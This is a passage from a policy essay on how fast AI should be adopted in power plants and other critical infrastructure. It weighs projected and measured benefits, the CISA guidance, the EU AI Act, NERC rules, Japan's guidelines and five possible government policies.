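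Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to help AI spread, even though they believe it spreads slowly for good safety reasons. In slides with the same title as their essay, Narayanan summarizes the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

They predict that adoption will be slow but do not consider slowness good in itself. The benefits of AI come from using it, and many obstacles to its use have nothing to do with safety. They argue that regulation can help a technology spread, and give small drones in the United States as an example. Companies were unsure what the law allowed until the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016, and drone use then grew quickly. They also want governments to pay for training and publish more data.

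They advise resilience because, as Mussington also argues, attackers can skip the slow work of changing an organisation. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list power grids among the systems that are now poorly defended, and want AI-assisted security testing for them.

Diffusion and resilience, the two halves of the advice, can conflict in a plant. If every power station installs the same product, one fault could affect them all. The 2025 essay warns of this danger when many applications rely on one model. Diffusion is compatible with resilience if several products are in use and each site has a working fallback.

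Narayanan and Kapoor also object to labelling whole fields "high-risk", because risk may vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. That is a good reason not to have one policy on "AI in utilities", which would cover both a model that reads meters and one that opens breakers.

#### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They say resilience is the most neglected defence and must become central.

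They write that slowing change can "buy valuable time", but that keeping things as they are should not become a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. When they find a bottleneck, they ask whether it could be eased. Clinical trials, for instance, limit how fast new drugs reach patients, so they ask whether testing could be faster and more efficient.

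The same question is useful for plants. Part of a five-year delay may be spent testing, and part waiting for a budget or an outage. Shortening the second part does not reduce safety.

### Would faster AI break the pattern?

The best-known critic is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors started asking chatbots for advice on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

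It also argues that learning in dangerous work does not have to be slow. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need two decades on the road.

The point about bold users applies well to shadow AI but much less to closed-loop AI, because nobody connects a model to a turbine on their own. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories, though it expects AI to help overcome those barriers.

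If better simulation and testing raised the rate of discovery in the worked example from 0.5 to 2 a year, six months of waiting would reveal as much as two years did before. Faster progress would probably also bring new versions more often, so lessons would go out of date sooner. Both effects favour shorter waits for plants, but testing would still be necessary.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI may spread slowly at first, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only weak evidence about AI itself. It also warns that delay can weaken security if defences slow down while adversaries speed up.

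*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement by the two camps in Asterisk, says that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. It also says that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn AI's strengths and weaknesses by using it, though it doesn't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

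Both camps also thought AI might still be too unreliable for "high-assurance settings" in 2029. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that an OpenAI model has already disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. That is a reason to be less confident in their reliability forecast, but it doesn't refute it, because a model can solve very hard problems and still do something absurd once in ten thousand attempts, and a control loop may run that many cycles in a day.

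### What the projections promise

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, says in the foreword to its report (IEA, 2025) that AI could free "huge amounts" of transmission capacity without new lines. On a page about the same work, the IEA estimates that wide adoption of existing applications could provide 175 gigawatts (GW) of extra capacity and save up to $110 billion a year. An article by IEA authors in the Italian energy publication RiEnergia attributes the $110 billion to the operation and maintenance of power plants and dates it to 2035.

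*New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*, a trade press article from Data Center Frontier, reports that advanced models could shorten outages by 30% to 50%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) has newer figures for energy savings.

| Area | What the IEA thinks AI could do |
|---|---|
| Transmission lines | Free up to 175 GW of capacity |
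| Power plant operation and maintenance | Save up to $110 billion a year by 2035 |
| Outages | Make them 30% to 50% shorter |
| Energy use worldwide | Save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of final consumption |
| Energy-intensive industry | Cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points |

The extra line capacity comes from knowing the weather better. A power line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags, and grid companies often set its limit as if every day were hot and still. Sensors and forecasts can show when wind is cooling the line and it can safely carry more. The 175 GW of extra capacity may exceed the growth in data centres' power needs up to 2030. But some of that gain comes from the sensors rather than AI, and the extra capacity shrinks on hot, still days, when air conditioners may need it most.

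All of these are projections of what could happen if companies adopted AI widely. If the $110 billion saving built up evenly from zero over ten years, starting one year late would forgo about $105 billion over that period. The true cost would probably be lower, since $110 billion is the IEA's upper limit.

Some of that loss will happen whatever governments decide about safety. A lack of skills was the largest barrier to adopting AI in both an IEA survey of energy companies and a wider Eurostat survey.

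### What deployments have measured

Results from working systems are patchier than the projections, and many come from companies that built or bought the system.

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported in 2019 that a neural network had raised the value of Google's wind power by about 20%. The network predicted the output of 700 MW of American wind farms 36 hours ahead, so the farms could promise deliveries to the grid in advance. But the 20% gain was relative to making no such promises, so it doesn't show how much better the network was than an ordinary forecast.

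For maintenance, the Italian utility Enel used machine learning to interpret readings from vibration sensors on power lines, and reportedly had 15% fewer outages. The supplier of a warning system at Duke Energy, an American utility, credits it with saving more than $34 million by catching a single fault early. But one catch is poor evidence of average performance. A buyer would also want to know how many faults the system missed and how often crews inspected healthy machines because of false alarms.

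AI's effect is easier to measure in wildfire detection, which matters to utilities because their lines start some of the worst fires. In 2023, California's fire agency began using AI to look for smoke in images from more than 1,000 cameras. In the first two months, the AI spotted 77 fires before anyone called 911. The count doesn't show how many minutes the agency gained, or how many of those fires would have grown.

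Some of the better evidence on worker safety comes from lorry drivers. Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied a camera system, also used in mines, that monitors a driver's eyes for signs of sleep. Alarms in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66% compared with a period when the system recorded silently, and by 95% when the employer was also told. The study counted fatigue events, not injuries, and much of the larger reduction probably came from drivers knowing that their manager would be told.

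In all of these cases the AI only monitors or predicts, and for such AI the result of the worked example is very different. If a hidden fault would cost $5 million instead of $200 million, waiting three years saves less than $400,000, so waiting pays only if the AI is worth less than about $130,000 a year.

### Benefits that need closed-loop AI

Google has used AI in its data centres both to advise operators and to control cooling directly. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a model had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, with operators carrying out its recommendations. Operators found this laborious, and by 2018 a newer version was controlling the cooling itself. It saved about 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. Direct control saved the operators time, but the energy figures for the two versions aren't comparable, so they don't show that it also saved more energy.

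Cooling is fairly forgiving, since temperatures change slowly, and Google's operators could return to the ordinary controls at any time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported smaller savings of about 9% and 13% at two other sites.

In at least one public case from heavy industry, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in 2022. The plant adopted it permanently the next year. The companies report 40% less steam use and correspondingly lower emissions than under manual control. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked for that part of the process. A plant that already has good automatic control would probably gain much less.

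Most of the benefits the IEA and these companies describe don't require an AI that acts by itself. The sorting in this table is rough.

| Benefit | Depth of AI it needs |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of wind, sun and demand | Monitoring or advisory |
| Warnings of worn parts, smoke or tired workers | Monitoring |
| More capacity from existing lines | Advisory, if staff can update the limits every hour or so |
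| Shorter outages | Monitoring to locate the fault, and automatic switching for the fastest recovery, which can follow fixed rules |
| Savings in slow processes, such as cooling | Advisory for some of the savings, closed-loop for the rest |
| Continuous fine adjustment of fast processes | Closed-loop |

For a company that can already use advisory AI, the cost of waiting for closed-loop AI is only the extra saving that closed-loop AI would bring. Suppose a chemical works spends $50 million a year on energy and a closed-loop model would save a tenth of it, or $5 million. That is close to the $5.2 million at which a three-year wait is no longer worthwhile. But if advisory AI can deliver half of that saving now, at little risk, waiting for the closed-loop version costs only $2.5 million a year. With the other figures in the worked example unchanged, the works would do best to use the advisory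 model now and wait a little under three years before letting a model control the process.

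## What do current rules slow down, and what could governments do instead?

Few binding rules stop a utility from letting AI control its equipment. The most specific limits are in voluntary guidance, and the strictest law, the EU's AI Act, will not apply to utilities' safety equipment until December 2027. When governments ask for caution, it is mostly in closed-loop control and safety decisions. They are less strict about monitoring, and Japan urges infrastructure companies to use AI in their defences.

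### The December 2025 principles

Agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and its advice falls under four principles.

Owners should start by understanding how AI fails. For example, a model can drift, becoming less accurate as the process moves away from the data it was trained on. Staff should be able to check its output against something else, such as another sensor or their own eyes and ears. The guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because they can produce plausible but false answers.

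The next principle is to consider whether the plant needs AI, since an established tool may do the job. In the guidance's example, a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. Owners should also get vendors to disclose any AI in their products, warn customers if it gives bad advice, and let customers switch it off. Data should flow out of the plant to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing connection into the plant.

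This principle also sets the main limit on how deeply AI should be adopted. Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

Under the third principle, on governance and testing, a company tries the model on test equipment, then on realistic hardware outside the live process, and only then in production. It also decides in advance how badly the model must perform before the plant reverts to a system without AI. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly for office IT, so a plant has few ready-made tests to use.

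The last principle is oversight. Owners should keep an inventory of AI components, log the AI's actions under its own identity, and work out how to bypass it in an emergency. Without an inventory, nobody can tell which plants to warn when a model turns out to be faulty.

The guidance barely restricts office AI. It accepts monitoring that only reads data, calls for a person to judge the AI's advice, and discourages closed-loop control without forbidding it. Several companies that sell AI monitoring, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance, though there are good engineering reasons to treat monitoring more leniently.

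Its main gap is that it doesn't address correlated failure. The advice is for individual owners, and none of the four principles deals with how many other plants run the same model. A hundred owners could follow all of it carefully and still buy the same product. More advice is coming from NIST. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would cover control systems as well as office IT.

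### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The vendor will have to manage the system's risks, document it, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The utility will have to assign competent staff to that oversight. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the authorities must receive a report within two days. Those reports could give plants that are waiting to adopt AI some of the information they need, if the authorities pass it on.

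Much depends on what "safety component" means. An explanatory recital in the 2024 text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect equipment or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

| AI system | High-risk under the 2024 text? |
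|---|---|
| A chatbot that drafts work orders | No |
| A detector that only looks for intruders on the control network | No, because of the cybersecurity exclusion |
| A model that watches water pressure to protect the pipes | Probably, since it resembles the Act's own example |
| A closed-loop model that adjusts a power station's boiler to save fuel | Unclear |
| A closed-loop model that adjusts a furnace in a steelworks | Not under the infrastructure entry |

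The boiler model's status is unclear. Its purpose is to run the process, not to protect anything, so it seems to fall outside the recital. But the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people, and a badly controlled boiler can do that. The Act may therefore regulate some monitoring more strictly than some closed-loop control, although the physical danger would suggest the opposite. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the 2026 amendments include clarifications of scope, so some of these answers may have changed.

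The cybersecurity exclusion helps defenders, since a utility can install an intrusion detector without waiting for a conformity assessment. However, the exclusion depends only on a tool's purpose. A security agent with permission to disconnect controllers would seem to qualify, even though it could stop a process as surely as a faulty control model could.

#### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those in the infrastructure entry, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The official reason for the delay was that the standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

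The postponement could bring some purchases forward. The Act's transitional rule generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards. That would be bad for plants that keep equipment for 15 years, because nobody would have assessed the exempt products.

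Heavy industry mostly falls under laws other than the AI Act. The negotiators agreed that machinery should not face overlapping product safety rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. A steelmaker could therefore face binding rules on AI in a machine's safety functions almost a year before a water company faces the AI Act's rules.

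The Act also addresses some informal use. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system by changing its purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. In principle, this could apply to a utility that made a chatbot part of its safety equipment, but it would be much harder to apply to an operator who asked a chatbot on their phone about an alarm.

### Grid rules written for people and machines

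NERC's reliability standards are binding on the North American high-voltage grid, but they cover people and conventional equipment and affect AI only indirectly. Grid control rooms must staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators, so AI can advise those operators but can't replace them. The requirement doesn't limit how closely they follow the advice.

Some conventional schemes trip generators or disconnect customers automatically when they detect conditions that engineers specified in advance. NERC requires the owner of such a scheme to submit it for review before putting it into service. A learned model that did the same job would probably need a review too. But NERC's definition refers to "predetermined" conditions, and it isn't clear that this covers a threshold a model learned from data.

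Current rules can miss updates to AI models. A NERC standard called CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches on their more important control computers, and staff must authorise any change to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering anything in that record, so the update may never trigger a review. If a hundred utilities use the tool, all of them could receive a new, untested model on the same night while their records show no change. Regulators could fix this fairly cheaply by counting a new model version as a change that staff must authorise.

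### Ranking uses by consequence

Idaho National Laboratory offers electric utilities a way to decide which uses of AI deserve the most care. The method, which Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, set out in February, has five steps:

1. The utility rates how well it currently does a job, such as dispatching repair crews, on a scale from 1 (improvised) to 5 (continuously improving), and identifies a problem that AI might solve.
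2. It picks a use from a catalogue that ranks each one by consequence (low, moderate, high or highest) and by readiness (ready now, emerging or future).
3. It checks its risk management, data, money, skills, legal position and objectives.
4. It plans the project in detail and decides whether to build the system, buy it or find a partner.
5. It chooses engineering controls and other safeguards to suit the consequences.

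A utility can do the first two steps and the risk part of the third in a single session, then stop if the answer is discouraging. The rating in the first step matters because AI suits some jobs better than others. If the utility already dispatches crews well, AI may help extend what works, but if nobody has written down how dispatch works, the utility needs to repair the process before trying to optimise it.

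Jones and colleagues aim to help utilities adopt AI successfully, not to slow them down. They open with the figure that 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI, but it covers many sectors and is weak evidence about power grids in particular. They treat AI as an assistant to human judgment and recommend starting small with data the utility already has. Under their method, a utility would adopt a forecasting tool quickly but hold back one that operates breakers until the safeguards were in place.

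The method is voluntary, though, and the utility grades itself, so a manager who wants a project approved could understate its consequences. The method also assesses one organisation at a time, so, like the December principles, it doesn't cover what happens when many utilities choose the same low-consequence product.

### Japan's draft guidelines

Japan's approach puts more weight on defence. On 18 May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the cabinet's cybersecurity office and several ministries asked infrastructure operators to prepare for faster and larger attacks. The notice, 内閣官房国家サイバー統括室's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), says that stronger defences should include actively using advanced AI. The agencies expect AI to help vendors find and fix flaws, and to help operators detect and respond to attacks.

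Draft guidelines followed on 5 August. *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that they contain 150 measures and warn that even closed networks "are not necessarily safe". *政府、重要インフラ向けサイバー攻撃 対策を統一へ 「サイバー保険」報道と約150項目のガイドライン案を整理* (三村, 2026), a Japanese-language summary of the 162-page draft, adds that the draft also rejects claims that a system is safe because it runs a specialised operating system or because its technical design is proprietary. This contradicts the popular belief that unusual old equipment protects Japan. Attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant through a private mobile network, which supports the draft's warning about closed networks.

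The measures are mostly familiar. Operators should manage security flaws and accounts, keep backups and logs, divide their networks and monitor them continuously. They should also plan to replace encryption that quantum computers could break, with 2035 as the general target. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, sees a shift from preventing attacks toward keeping services running and recovering when defences fail.

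The guidelines are meant to turn common standards, which took effect in October, into detailed rules for each industry. The government planned to finish the guidelines by the end of September. They are mainly about security, so they push operators toward using AI for monitoring but leave open whether AI should run a boiler.

### Barring Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models from sensitive infrastructure and federal contract work, The Record reported. The recommendation, made in a committee report, has no legal force. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, which is a version of the lock-in argument. Their examples of American users were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which are better evidence that the models are popular than that power stations use them.

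The proposal responds to a reasonable concern. The December principles also remind owners that foreign governments can give orders to companies based in their countries, and a hidden backdoor in a widely used model could affect many plants at once. A ban would remove that danger at every level of use, including in the office.

Moving plants off Chinese models would do little about accidental faults, which models from any country can have. It might concentrate the market if those plants all switched to the same American model. The Chinese models in question can be downloaded and run on a plant's own computers, with no connection to the developer. Replacing one with a model that runs only in a vendor's cloud would remove a possible backdoor but add a new outside connection.

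A maintenance tool from an American company may contain a Chinese model without the buyer knowing. Enforcing any ban would therefore require vendors to disclose their underlying models, which would be useful for other policies too.

### Five policies compared

Governments have options besides slowing AI adoption or leaving it alone. The table compares five policies as if each were the only one adopted, although several could be combined.

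| Policy | Effect on correlated failure | Effect on defence | Cost | Enforceable despite shadow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General slowdown | Fewer plants exposed, with the flaw still in place | Harmful if it delays monitoring | High | Poorly |
| Limits graded by consequence | Strong at large sites, weak for many small ones | Small, if monitoring stays lightly regulated | Moderate | Well for controllers, poorly for advice |
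| Cap on one model's or supplier's share | The most direct, if the models are really independent | Mixed | Moderate, and hard to predict | Only for products on record |
| Required manual-operation drills | Shorter outages, but no fewer faults | Better recovery | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Quick adoption for monitoring and defence only | Little added risk if the AI can't act | Probably helpful, on thin evidence | Moderate | Partly |

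#### A general slowdown

Hardly anyone recommends slowing all AI in utilities, and none of the governments discussed here does. The closest examples are the water utilities that have tried to ban their own use of generative AI. The policy has one real advantage as a safety buffer, because it doesn't require the regulator to know where the flaws are.

The strongest objection to a general slowdown is that it would hold back intrusion detectors, forecasts and maintenance warnings along with very different tools, such as models that open valves.

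Shadow AI, meaning unapproved AI use by staff, makes the problem worse. A regulator can stop a utility from buying an approved assistant, but staff can still use AI tools on their phones, without the logs and access controls that the approved assistant would have had.

Governments might achieve more by giving regulators a narrower power to order plants to switch off a particular product once someone finds a serious fault in it, much as aviation authorities ground one type of aircraft. This would require the inventory that the December principles recommend, and a fallback at every plant that uses the product.

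#### Limits graded by consequence

Many more people support graded limits. The EU's high-risk list and the Idaho method are both examples, and the allied agencies come close by discouraging AI control without a person in the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to labelling whole fields high-risk also supports graded limits, provided that tasks are what get graded. Bounded deployment, which limits what an AI can do to the equipment, would be a natural condition for approving the riskier uses.

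Graded limits put the strictest requirements on AI uses where a mistake could hurt someone. A model that schedules meter readings might need no approval, while one that adjusts a turbine would need tests, a fixed limit on its commands and a working fallback. The burden falls mainly on uses built deeply into operations, which are also the hardest to reverse.

Grading an AI product only by what it does at each site misses the combined effect of many sites using it. Suppose a regulator exempts power stations below 10 megawatts (MW) because losing one would hardly matter, and 500 stations of 8 MW each install the same model. Together they produce 4 gigawatts (GW), more than the 3 GW of reserves in the earlier example. Germany's 50.2 hertz problem arose in this way, from hundreds of thousands of solar systems that were harmless individually. To avoid it, a regulator would have to grade the product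 by everything it controls across all sites, as well as by what it does at each one.

Inspectors can enforce limits on closed-loop AI fairly well, because they can compare the program on a physical controller with the approved one. Limits on AI advice are harder to enforce, because a chatbot on an operator's phone leaves no trace in the plant's records.

#### A cap on one model or supplier

No government seems to have capped the share of a country's plants that one AI model may control. The support for such a cap comes from theory, mainly *The Honest Quorum Problem* and Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on algorithmic monoculture. Grid engineers already apply a similar limit to hardware. Britain's planning standard, for instance, allows a single fault to disconnect at most 1,800 MW of generation, even if such faults are infrequent. A cap would apply the same reasoning to software faults, and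 it is simple to calculate from a grid's reserves.

A cap would be more complicated to run. The regulator would need a register of AI products and the models they use, and the grid operator would have to work out how much of the output running at any time each model controls. Someone would also have to decide what happens when a model reaches the limit. Refusing new buyers would reward the plants that bought first, which may be the least careful ones.

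A charge might work better than refusal. If one model controlled 4 GW on a grid with 3 GW of reserves, the plants using it could pay for another gigawatt of reserves. They would then bear some of the cost their choice imposes on other grid users, and a plant that benefited greatly from the model could still use it.

The most serious objection to a cap is that having more suppliers may not prevent simultaneous failures. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so ten suppliers might satisfy the cap and their products could still fail together. The objection is weaker for faulty updates and break-ins at a vendor, which affect only that vendor's customers. A cap is also easier to defend for closed-loop control than for security tools, where it could force a small waterworks to buy a worse detector than its neighbour's.

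A register would miss shadow AI. If most operators privately consult the same popular chatbot, its true share of the advice they get could far exceed any cap.

#### Required manual-operation drills

People who disagree about AI support drills. The allied agencies want staff to keep their manual skills and AI systems to have a fallback. The American electric companies behind the "MacGyver Project" want to keep hand-operated switches, and Bakalinskyi and McDonough draw a similar lesson from Ukraine. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

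Something like this already exists for control rooms. NERC requires the main grid operators to test their backup arrangements every year, which includes running on them for at least two continuous hours. That is a modest test, because real incidents have lasted days.

Governments could require two kinds of drill. In the cheaper kind, the plant switches off its AI and runs on conventional automation for a shift, which shows whether the old controller still works and whether staff can diagnose a fault without the AI. In the harder kind, crews work without any digital controls. If a power station gives each of its 60 operators two days of drills a year, and covering for an operator costs $600 a day, the annual total is $72,000, less than 2% of the $5 million a year that closed-loop AI saved in the chemical works example.

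The strongest objection to drills is that they don't prevent failures. If forty stations trip together, they still cause a blackout, and drilled crews only end it sooner. An exercise on a live chemical process could also cause the accident it was meant to prepare for. Simulators avoid that danger but can't show whether a particular hand valve has rusted shut.

Shadow AI hardly interferes with enforcement, because the drill tests how the crew performs. An inspector can ask them to leave their phones outside and watch them work. If they can't explain an alarm without a chatbot, the drill has revealed a dependence that a survey of approved software would miss.

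#### Quick adoption for monitoring and defence

Japan's government comes closest to supporting this policy, because it asks operators to use advanced AI in their defences. Mussington's "governed adoption" would also allow it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for power grids. The EU's cybersecurity exclusion removes one obstacle, though perhaps nobody planned it as part of such a policy.

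A government that wanted quick adoption would have to do more than permit it. Small waterworks often lack the people to install a detector or answer its alerts, so the government might achieve more by funding a shared team of analysts than by paying for software. It could also require recipients to publish how the AI performed compared with ordinary fixed rules, which would begin to fill the largest gap in the evidence.

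Some staff may also use unapproved tools less if they have approved ones. An engineer who can ask a licensed assistant about a suspicious connection has less need to paste the details into a public chatbot. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in plants, and a security tool won't help staff who mainly want help writing reports.

The best argument against the policy is that a detector may later gain the power to act on the plant. If a vendor's update gave it that power, neither the EU's exclusion nor a NERC baseline would necessarily reveal the change. Governments could create a physical barrier by funding only monitors that sit behind a one-way gateway. They could also treat any security tool that can send commands to the plant as closed-loop AI.
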